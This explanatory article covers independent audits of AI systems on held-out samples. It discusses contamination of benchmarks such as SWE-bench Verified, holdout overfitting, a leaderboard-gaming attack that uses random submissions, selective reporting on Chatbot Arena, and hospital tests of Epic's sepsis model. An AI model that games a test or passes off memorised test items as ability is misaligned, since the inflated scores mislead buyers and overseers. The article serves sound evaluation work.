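# Independent audits of deployed AI systems on test samples the vendor did not design

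## What is an independent audit on a held-out sample?

An independent audit on a held-out sample is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) product by someone other than the company that sells it, on cases that the company neither chose nor saw beforehand. The auditor runs the product on those cases, compares its outputs with the correct answers and reports how often they match. Such audits are needed because the accuracy figure in a sales brochure usually comes from the seller. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent practice among companies that build the most capable models as "grading their own homework".

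An audit involves three parties. The vendor is the company that develops or sells the system. The deployer is the organisation that buys it and uses it on real cases, such as a hospital, a bank or a housing office. The auditor tests the system and reports on it, and is independent if it is neither the vendor nor the vendor's agent. A deployer can therefore be an independent auditor of a system it bought, as hospitals were when they tested a widely sold sepsis prediction model.

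A held-out sample is a set of test cases that the vendor neither chose nor saw. The auditor draws them from a sampling frame, the full list of real cases that the test is meant to represent, such as every patient admitted to a hospital last year. Each case has a reference label, the answer that the auditor treats as correct when scoring the system's output.

Keeping the test sample secret helps prevent contamination, which is the presence of test cases, or close copies of them, in the data the vendor uses to build or tune the system. Systems trained on a test's contents, or even on its format, may score higher than they would on unseen data, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies.

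Medical researchers use a related term, external validation, for a test on cases from a place or time other than those used in development. The term specifies where the data came from but not who ran the test, so a vendor can carry out an external validation itself, at a hospital it chooses.

### The model and the system around it

Deployers seldom buy a bare model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure of calculations that uses them). A system is the model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Sun and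 colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, as well as the academic literature, and found that definitions often leave the boundary between model and system ambiguous.

The parts added to a model change its results. In a hospital prediction tool, they include the feed from the patient records, the screen that a nurse sees and the threshold score above which the tool raises an alarm. In a product built on a large language model, they include the standing instructions given to the model, any retrieval step that fetches documents, and filters that block certain inputs or outputs. A vendor's figure for the model alone may therefore be a poor guide to how the installed product performs. In its ARIA evaluations, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) tests what it calls an "application", a system based on generative AI that it reaches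 through a programming interface. Such an interface often gives the auditor only black-box access, which means the auditor can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the system's internals.

Even a product name may not identify the system tested. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems, developers said that the name Claude covers several model families, versions and modes, which users reach through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the fault-reporting forms in the study collected only the model's name.

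Products also change after a test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". Model currency refers to whether the version tested is the version in use, and whether that is the vendor's up-to-date version. Version pinning partly addresses this problem by fixing a named version of a model so that it does not change without notice.

### Who does the evaluating

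*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the conventional division of audits into three classes, based on the auditor's relation to the company. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract with the company examines the product or hires someone to do so, typically to check that it meets the contract's terms. A public agency testing software it is buying would be an example. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose examines the product, usually under standards set in advance.

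People use these labels loosely. Raji and colleagues note that some would call a consultant on the vendor's payroll a third party, while others would deny that such a consultant provides external oversight. By convention, the academics and journalists who exposed many of the best-known failures of AI systems are not considered auditors. The label therefore does not show whether an audit is independent of the vendor. A hospital that tests a tool it has bought is independent, even though it is a second party. A consultancy hired by the vendor may advertise a third-party audit while acting as the vendor's agent. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party audit when the company under audit picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

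Regulations mostly leave companies to assess their own systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds self-assessment in 90 of 136 provisions. Thirty allow an independent third party, and some offer a choice between the two. The independent checks are concentrated in financial supervision and data protection, which already had outside reviewers before AI.

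### Performance tests and document reviews

The word "audit" can refer to a performance test or to a document or process review. A performance test runs the system on cases and scores its outputs. A document or process review uses records and interviews to examine how an organisation built and manages the system. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca in which auditors interviewed key decision-makers and read sample documentation. One participant remarked, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The procedure in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also starts from documents that the company submits, which the auditor verifies and compares with set criteria.

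Such reviews can show whether anyone monitors a system for faults, which a score on a test sample cannot, but they do not produce an error rate. Raji and colleagues report that HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that reviewed the documentation of just one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. A buyer who heard only that HireVue had been audited would have learned nothing about how accurate the software was.

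The term "audit" is still loosely defined. *AI auditing* (2024) offers a widely used definition: any independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as the aim. This allows the auditor to be a team inside the vendor if that team is separate enough from the engineers. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses "evaluation" only for the test that takes place within an audit. Brundage and colleagues require deep access to non-public information for what they call frontier AI auditing, so they would class a black-box test on a held-out sample as an assessment. Loose definitions can lead to what *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) discusses as "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to a poor system.

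The idea of auditing came to AI from older industries. Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields, and objected that AI policy had focused on audits that companies commission, run and pay for themselves. They also described a failure by a public tester, NIST, which had tested face recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It therefore missed that the products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The gap drew attention only after outside researchers published *Gender Shades*.

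Two years later, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took up the question in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability. The agency found internal evaluation more mature than independent evaluation but thought internal evaluation was unlikely to be sufficient. It said an audit should cover whether the system suits its purpose and performs as claimed, as well as data quality, management controls, documentation and disclosure. A performance test covers the first two items but few of the others.

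### Four decisions behind a test result

NIST's experience with face recognition shows that an outside tester is not enough if the test measures the wrong thing. Any performance figure depends on four decisions, and the vendor may have made some of them even when an outsider ran the test.

1. Which cases? Someone has to define the sampling frame and draw from it. A set of clear, well-lit photographs and a week's worth of images from a station camera will give different results for the same face recognition product.
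2. Which reference labels? For a tool that finds fractures on X-rays, the label might come from the original radiologist's report or from a panel of specialists who reread the image. The two will sometimes disagree.
3. Which scoring rule? The rule turns outputs into a number. It settles, for example, whether a chatbot that answers correctly on one of five attempts has passed, and whether the report breaks results down by group.
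4. Which version and settings? These include the threshold, the instructions given to a language model and even the company that hosts it, since different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, as the International Network's guidance points out.

That guidance similarly divides a test protocol into selecting items, formatting prompts, querying the model and scoring its outputs.

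Different parties often control different parts of an audit. In July 2026, NIST published the plan for a programme in which outside organisations supply a task and a dataset that nobody else can access (NIST, 2026). Vendors submit models, and NIST provides the metrics and scores the results. Vendors have no say over the cases or the scoring, and contamination is unlikely. However, they choose which model to submit, and it may not be the version their customers use. The programme began with three tests and results from a single model.

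An outside auditor may also use the developer's own test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, lists both confirming evaluations and adding independence of method among the uses of outside assessments. An outsider who only repeats the developer's test can catch a falsely reported score, but does not examine the developer's choice of cases, labels and scoring rule.

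Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found such divisions among government testers too. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Kenya's institute built new test tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published record shows no Kenyan role in running the models. The European Union's AI Office did the reverse, running tests that others had devised ("execution without design" in the paper's terms). In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computers, funding and model access behind it never had more than partial independence.

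Independence therefore comes in degrees, and a buyer learns little from a bare claim that an audit was independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading three things from 0 to 3: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor and the system share technical components, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. For control, the lowest grade is self-review, and the highest requires an auditor who has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company. The lowest of the three grades becomes the grade for the whole audit. The scheme concerns AI agents, but this rule applies reasonably well to the four decisions, because a vendor who picks only easy cases can spoil a test even if its labels, scoring and version are sound. The paper also cautions that a badly designed audit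 can earn a high grade and still produce only irrelevant evidence.

### Reading the results

In a hypothetical example, an auditor runs a system on 1,000 cases, 100 of which are true cases of what the system is meant to detect.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Non-cases | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 80 of 100 (80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 810 of 900 (90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 80 of 170 (47%). More than half of the flagged cases are therefore false alarms, even though sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%. Accuracy, the share of all cases and non-cases that the system classifies correctly, is 89%, slightly lower than the 90% that a system would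 score if it never flagged anything.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is in the sample. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases were true, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and positive predictive value would drop to 14%. A vendor that tests on a sample rich in true cases can report a correctly calculated figure that is higher than any ordinary deployer will see.

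These results also depend on the threshold. Lowering it might let the system catch 90 of the 100 true cases in the original sample but produce 180 false alarms. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, while specificity would fall to 80% and positive predictive value to 33%, even though the underlying model would be the same.

Vendors and researchers often quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every true case scores above every non-case. Because the AUROC measures only this ranking, a hospital cannot learn from it how many alarms its nurses will have to answer, or how many of those will be false.

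## Why does a sample chosen by the developer flatter the system?

A vendor can calculate an accuracy figure correctly and publish it in good faith even though its customers will never get results that good. The sample may contain too many easy cases. The developers may have tuned the system to the test, or test cases may have ended up in the training data. Choices about scoring may happen to favour the system, and the published figure may be the best of several attempts.

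### Easy and hard cases

If a system is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, its overall accuracy is the average of the two rates, weighted by each kind's share of the sample. When 90% of the sample is easy, accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. When only 60% is easy, accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%. Moving a tenth of the sample from easy to hard cases lowers accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, even though the system stays the same.

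Vendors can end up with easy samples for practical reasons. They test on the cases they can get, which are often complete records and clear images. A hospital that can share its data with a software company probably keeps better records than most. Hard cases also take experts longer to label, so a team with a deadline may leave them for later.

The mix of cases tested can also make honestly reported figures from two companies impossible to compare. California required companies testing driverless cars to report disengagements, which occur when a car leaves self-driving mode. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that developers may choose different vehicles, routes and environments. A company's disengagement rate therefore depends on the roads it tests on as well as its software.

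A vendor can reduce the problem by publishing separate results for easy and hard cases. A buyer that knows its own mix of easy and hard cases can then reweight the results to match. This works only if the buyer can tell which of its cases count as hard, and if its hard cases resemble the vendor's.

### Tuning to a test set

Developers normally divide their data into a training set, from which the system learns, and a holdout set, on which they measure its accuracy. The holdout score is a fair estimate of accuracy on similar cases as long as the holdout set has not influenced the system. In practice, developers check the score, adjust the system and check again. They keep the changes that raised the score, including some that help only on those particular cases. The holdout set therefore influences the system through the developers' decisions, even if the system never trains on it, and the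 score tends to overstate accuracy on new cases.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect on data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label that was in effect a coin toss, and put half the records in a holdout set. No system could be right more than 50% of the time on new records. A simulated analyst then did the following:

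1. Measure how strongly each attribute correlates with the label in the training set and in the holdout set.
2. Keep the attributes whose correlation points the same way in both sets and exceeds a minimum strength in both.
3. Let the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations vote on each label.
4. Score the result on the same holdout set.

The reported accuracy was over 63%, and a rough calculation explains the 13 points above 50%. Because of step 2, each chosen attribute happened to correlate slightly with the holdout labels and could predict them about 50.6% of the time on its own. When 500 attributes vote, their combined advantage is 500 times that of a single attribute, while the random scatter is only about 22 times as large (the square root of 500). The combined vote is then right about 63% of the time on the holdout set, but still 50% of the time on any other data.

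Dwork and colleagues also designed a remedy, Thresholdout, which lets the analyst use the holdout set only indirectly. It compares the training score with the holdout score. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ by more than a set amount, about four percentage points in the experiment, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added. The analyst therefore learns little about the holdout set beyond whether there has been overfitting. In the experiment this prevented the false result, though the guarantee no longer holds once the analyst has overfitted too many times.

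Public competitions have the same weakness, because entrants can submit repeatedly and see their score each time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. An entrant submits many files of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the files that scored above 50%, and submits a final file containing the majority answer for each item. On a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, 400 random files would raise the expected score of the final entry from 50% to about 57%.

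The Ladder, an alternative leaderboard, shows an entrant a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best, and otherwise repeats that best score. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack produces an error that grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so quadrupling the submissions doubles the error. With the Ladder, the worst possible error grows very slowly, with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

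Reuse does not always do much damage. When Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, they found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking. They suggest that people who use a test only to check whether their latest version is well above their previous best are already doing much the same thing as the Ladder. The risk of overfitting is greater for a team that acts on every small change in the score.

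### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many public tests and their answers appear. A vendor may therefore train on a test without intending to.

One way to detect this is to write a new test that is as similar as possible to the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular public set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, which the researchers matched to the originals by number of steps and size of answer. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. Others solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was not harder.

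Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems word for word tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. A model with a 6% drop still solved more than half of the new problems, so an inflated score did not mean that the model could only recite answers.

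By 2026, researchers were finding contamination in leading models too, particularly on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models must repair 500 real faults in public software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three reproduced the original human repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. The questioning model had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for such leaks.

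The same investigation shows how such knowledge raises a score. The hidden tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only", which was not an explicit requirement in the task description. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had appeared in a later release of the software. An equally skilled programmer who didn't know about that release could have written a sensible fix and still failed the tests.

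Estimates of how much models remember depend on what counts as remembering. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified problems for every model it examined, but it counts recall of the affected files as well as of the repair itself. A model can sometimes guess a file name from how programmers usually organise code. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), an earlier study found that models named the right files up to 76% of the time on this test and up to 53% of the time on files from outside it. Recall of actual repairs or test details is therefore stronger evidence, and *Schrödinger's Code Repository* found it on more than 18% of the problems for each model.

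*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) has more direct evidence. It examined four base models, which are language models before the tuning that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one question from a public test, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of one coding test this way, including a spelling mistake in the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, marking every leaked question as wrong.

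| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The top-ranked model fell to last place. The adjusted figures do not measure true ability, because a model might have solved some leaked items without seeing them beforehand. The method also misses leaks that the model did not write out. But the gap between losses of 1.3 and 16.6 points is wide enough to show that contamination affects some vendors' scores far more than others'.

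*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also covers finished products. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, scored 68.0% on 89 coding tasks with slightly altered requirements or starting code, compared with 83.8% on the originals. The altered tasks may have been harder, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues had ruled out for their arithmetic problems by testing people. On 9 of 63 tasks from a different benchmark, the model mentioned what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests that nobody had given it, while its predecessor did so on one. Memory of the test is a more likely explanation for this result.

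According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening three coding benchmarks for signs of memorisation and leaving the suspect problems out of the headline figures. A buyer still has to trust that screening, since outsiders rarely see the training data. An auditor with a held-out sample does not need to rely on it.

### Choices in scoring

Someone has to decide how to score even a representative, uncontaminated sample. Each invented example below involves a choice that a reasonable person could defend.

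One reason is that the labels used to score the system can share its errors. For example, a tool might look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. A panel with access to later test results finds that 100 patients had the disease, but the radiologists on duty had reported only 80 of them. The tool learned from reports like theirs and has the same trouble with faint cases, so it flags 72 of the 80 reported patients and 4 of the 20 missed ones. Its sensitivity is 90% (72 of 80) when measured against the radiologists' reports, but 76% (76 of 100) when measured against the panel's findings. The vendor might use the reports because they already exist and a panel is expensive. Labels also mattered in the dispute over the sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of hospital records software.

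Excluding difficult cases can also inflate a system's measured accuracy. Suppose a bank must process every handwritten form it receives, including bad scans, and buys software to read them. The vendor tested the software on 1,000 forms but removed 100 bad scans as unreadable. The software read 855 of the other 900 correctly, which is 95%. It would have read 40 of the bad scans correctly, so its accuracy on all 1,000 forms is 89.5%.

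The unit of analysis is whatever the test counts as one case. A hospital alarm system scores 1,000 patients without the condition every hour for 50 hours each, producing 50,000 scores and 500 false alarms. If each hour is a case, specificity is 99%. If each patient is a case and the false alarms are spread over 250 patients, specificity is 75%. Both figures are correct, but a nurse who has to visit the patients will care more about the second. Lin and colleagues make the same point about crash counts, which mean little without the number of miles or trips behind them.

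Choosing a threshold using the test results can make the system's reported performance too high. For example, a system with a threshold of 60 flags 40 of 50 true cases in a test, a sensitivity of 80%. The developers notice that three of the missed cases scored 58 or 59, so they lower the threshold to 58 and report 86%. The next 50 true cases will probably not include three with those scores. If 40 score at least 60 and only one scores 58 or 59, sensitivity is 82%.

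Two defensible labels, two exclusion rules, two units of analysis and five thresholds give 40 possible headline figures from a single run of the system. A team that makes these choices after seeing the results can drift towards a high figure without meaning to, because only a disappointing score prompts people to look for mistakes in the labels.

### The best of several tries

Developers usually build several variants of a system, test them all and release the one that scores highest. If they report that score, it will tend to be too high, even if every variant is equally good.

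If a vendor scores ten variants of a system on 500 cases, and each variant has a true accuracy of 80%, their scores will still vary by chance. The standard error, the typical size of that variation, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179, or 1.79 percentage points. Each variant has about a 93.3% chance of scoring below 82.7%. If the variants' errors are independent, the chance that all ten score below 82.7% is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so the best of the ten will score above 82.7% about half the time. The average best score is slightly higher. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, which gives 80% + 1.54 × 1.79% = 82.8%.

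A vendor that picks the best score from ten variants tested on 500 cases would report, on average, 82.8% for a system that is right 80% of the time. Testing more variants raises the reported score only slowly, to an average of about 83.6% with 27 variants. Using 5,000 cases instead of 500 reduces the inflation for ten variants from 2.8 points to about 0.9.

The variants' errors are seldom independent. Variants of one system tend to fail on the same cases, and a sample that happens to be easy raises all their scores, so picking the best one inflates the score less. If the scores of the ten variants had a correlation of 0.75, the expected inflation would be half as large, about 1.4 points. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants may need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending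 on how alike they are. An outsider cannot work out the right correction because the vendor does not publish the number of variants or their scores.

Selection matters most when competing systems differ only slightly. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to be statistical evidence that the higher model was better, even before allowing for hidden variants.

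If the variants differ in quality, testing them all and choosing the best is sensible, and some of the gain is real. The vendor can find out how much by testing the chosen variant again on fresh cases.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to calculate a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test many variants privately and publish a score only for the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site.

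To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four entries from other companies or laboratories between them. They also submitted two variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The identical copies scored differently purely by chance. Their margins of error were about ±20 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average. This error would shrink as each copy collected more votes.

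The paper also simulated the effect, but its figures are less consistent. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from twenty.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the site, rejected the 100-point figure as unrelated to Chatbot Arena. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes LMArena's own simulation, in which the scores of 50 identical submissions differed negligibly. The note adds that the researchers had only drawn random numbers from a normal distribution, so their result depended entirely on the spread they assumed.

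This criticism weakens the 100-point estimate, but the problem remains. The scores of identical copies differ only by chance, while companies test variants that also differ in quality and style. The gain from choosing among those variants depends on how much they differ, which nobody outside the companies knows because the rejected variants' scores are private.

LMArena also disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put their share at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about the definition of "open". Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the site's data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose trained parameters are public, or 38.6% in total.

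On private testing, the operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. They also denied that submitting several variants automatically gives an advantage, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by the reply about published scores because it did not address companies' freedom to test dozens of models and leave the lower scores unpublished. The operators' rule would remove the inflation due to chance only if the published score came entirely from votes cast after the company chose which model to release.

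Private testing also gives companies more Arena questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely resembles the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data helped little on other tasks, so much of the improvement was specific to that kind of test.

### When the outside test is unfair

Vendors sometimes reply that they know what their system is for and that an outsider's sample can make it look worse than it is, and they can be right. If nine in ten of a buyer's cases are easy, the system in the first example is 91.5% accurate for that buyer, and an auditor who tests it on a sample with 40% hard cases will report a misleading 81%. An auditor may also include cases the product isn't meant to handle, such as children's X-rays in a test of a tool for adults.

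Errors in the test can also lower a score. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes for not using a function name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI had helped create this version of the benchmark, and three experts had reviewed each problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. A vendor has an interest in finding such faults, but other people can check each one.

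Sometimes auditors and developers disagree about what to measure. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, had different false positive rates for different racial groups, to the disadvantage of Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. A new sample would not have settled the argument. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) explains that such analyses can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data if nobody has first specified what counts as fair.

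Some tests are also impossible without the vendor's help. Lin and colleagues cite a comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over 7.14 million miles, which relied on mileage data that public crash databases do not contain. They argue that a company's involvement does not invalidate an evaluation, as long as the company is open about its methods and outsiders can repeat the work where feasible.

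The vendor's objection is therefore sound when the outside sample differs from the buyer's real cases, when the labels are wrong, or when the auditor has set up the product incorrectly. It fails when the buyer will give the system the same kinds of difficult cases. A hospital where 40% of cases are hard should expect 81%, even if the vendor measured its 91.5% carefully. The vendor can contribute its knowledge without choosing the cases, by stating the intended use and challenging doubtful labels before anyone sees the scores.

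## What happened when hospitals tested the Epic sepsis model themselves?

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment improves their chances, so hospitals want a warning before the diagnosis is obvious. Epic Systems, whose records software holds data on more than 325 million patients, supplies a tool that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Outsiders have tested two versions of the tool and found that the first performed well below Epic's figures, while the second roughly matched them.

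### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Its information sheet for customers gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital had the tool, published what they described as its first independent validation. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. The researchers counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, which is within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. The table below is based on their published counts.

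| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552) and positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971). Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one who developed sepsis at any point in the stay. Re-examining patients at every high score to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours would have taken 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

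Doctors still gave antibiotics promptly to 60% of the 1,709 sepsis patients the tool missed. The tool flagged only 183 septic patients whom doctors had not treated in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

### Why Michigan's figure was lower

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, blamed the labels Epic used in developing the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and set its onset at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect built a tool to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team instead used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

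The tool also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the score can rise because a doctor already suspects it. Researchers call this label leakage. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect across 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The researchers extracted scores the hospital had already stored, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). They calculated the results three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

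| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before the first sign of treatment, the tool ranked patients no better than chance.

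Leakage explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because any model has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and relied on data such as vital signs, age and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, so more than half of the drop for Epic's tool may reflect the difficulty of early prediction.

When every score was counted (first row of the table), the tool had a higher AUROC at Michigan than on Epic's own information sheet. Counting different scores changed the AUROC by 0.25, even though the tool, hospital and patients were the same.

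Differences between hospitals probably contributed as well. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of version 1 at nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 encounters. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained each hospital's result, and these ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The tool tended to do worse where sepsis was more common. About 12% of patients had sepsis at the two hospitals with the lowest results, compared with less than 5% at the two with the highest. But none of the nine reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range, so the choice of hospital alone doesn't explain Michigan's low result.

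Version 1 also did poorly in two county emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters there. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Positive predictive value rose to 31.4% if any sepsis during the stay counted, but half of the alerts for these septic patients came after sepsis had begun. The alerts were live, so they may have prompted some of the antibiotic and culture orders that the study used to identify sepsis.

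### Epic's reply

Epic said the Michigan researchers had tested a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning that should come before real use, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to catch more possible cases, but that doctors and nurses would want a higher threshold that produced fewer false alarms. It added that the tool would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

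A different threshold would not have changed the low AUROC, and a higher one would have pushed sensitivity below 33%. Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's hospital used the same threshold, 6, for its real alerts.

Epic had better evidence in studies of patient outcomes. It cited research at Prisma Health in South Carolina, covering 11,500 patients, in which use of the tool was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Epic (2021) also publicised a study at MetroHealth in Cleveland. According to *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, an interview in Healthcare IT News, patients in that study received antibiotics almost an hour sooner. An inaccurate alert can still help if it prompts busy staff to act, and a test of accuracy does not measure that benefit. However, Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time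 to antibiotics.

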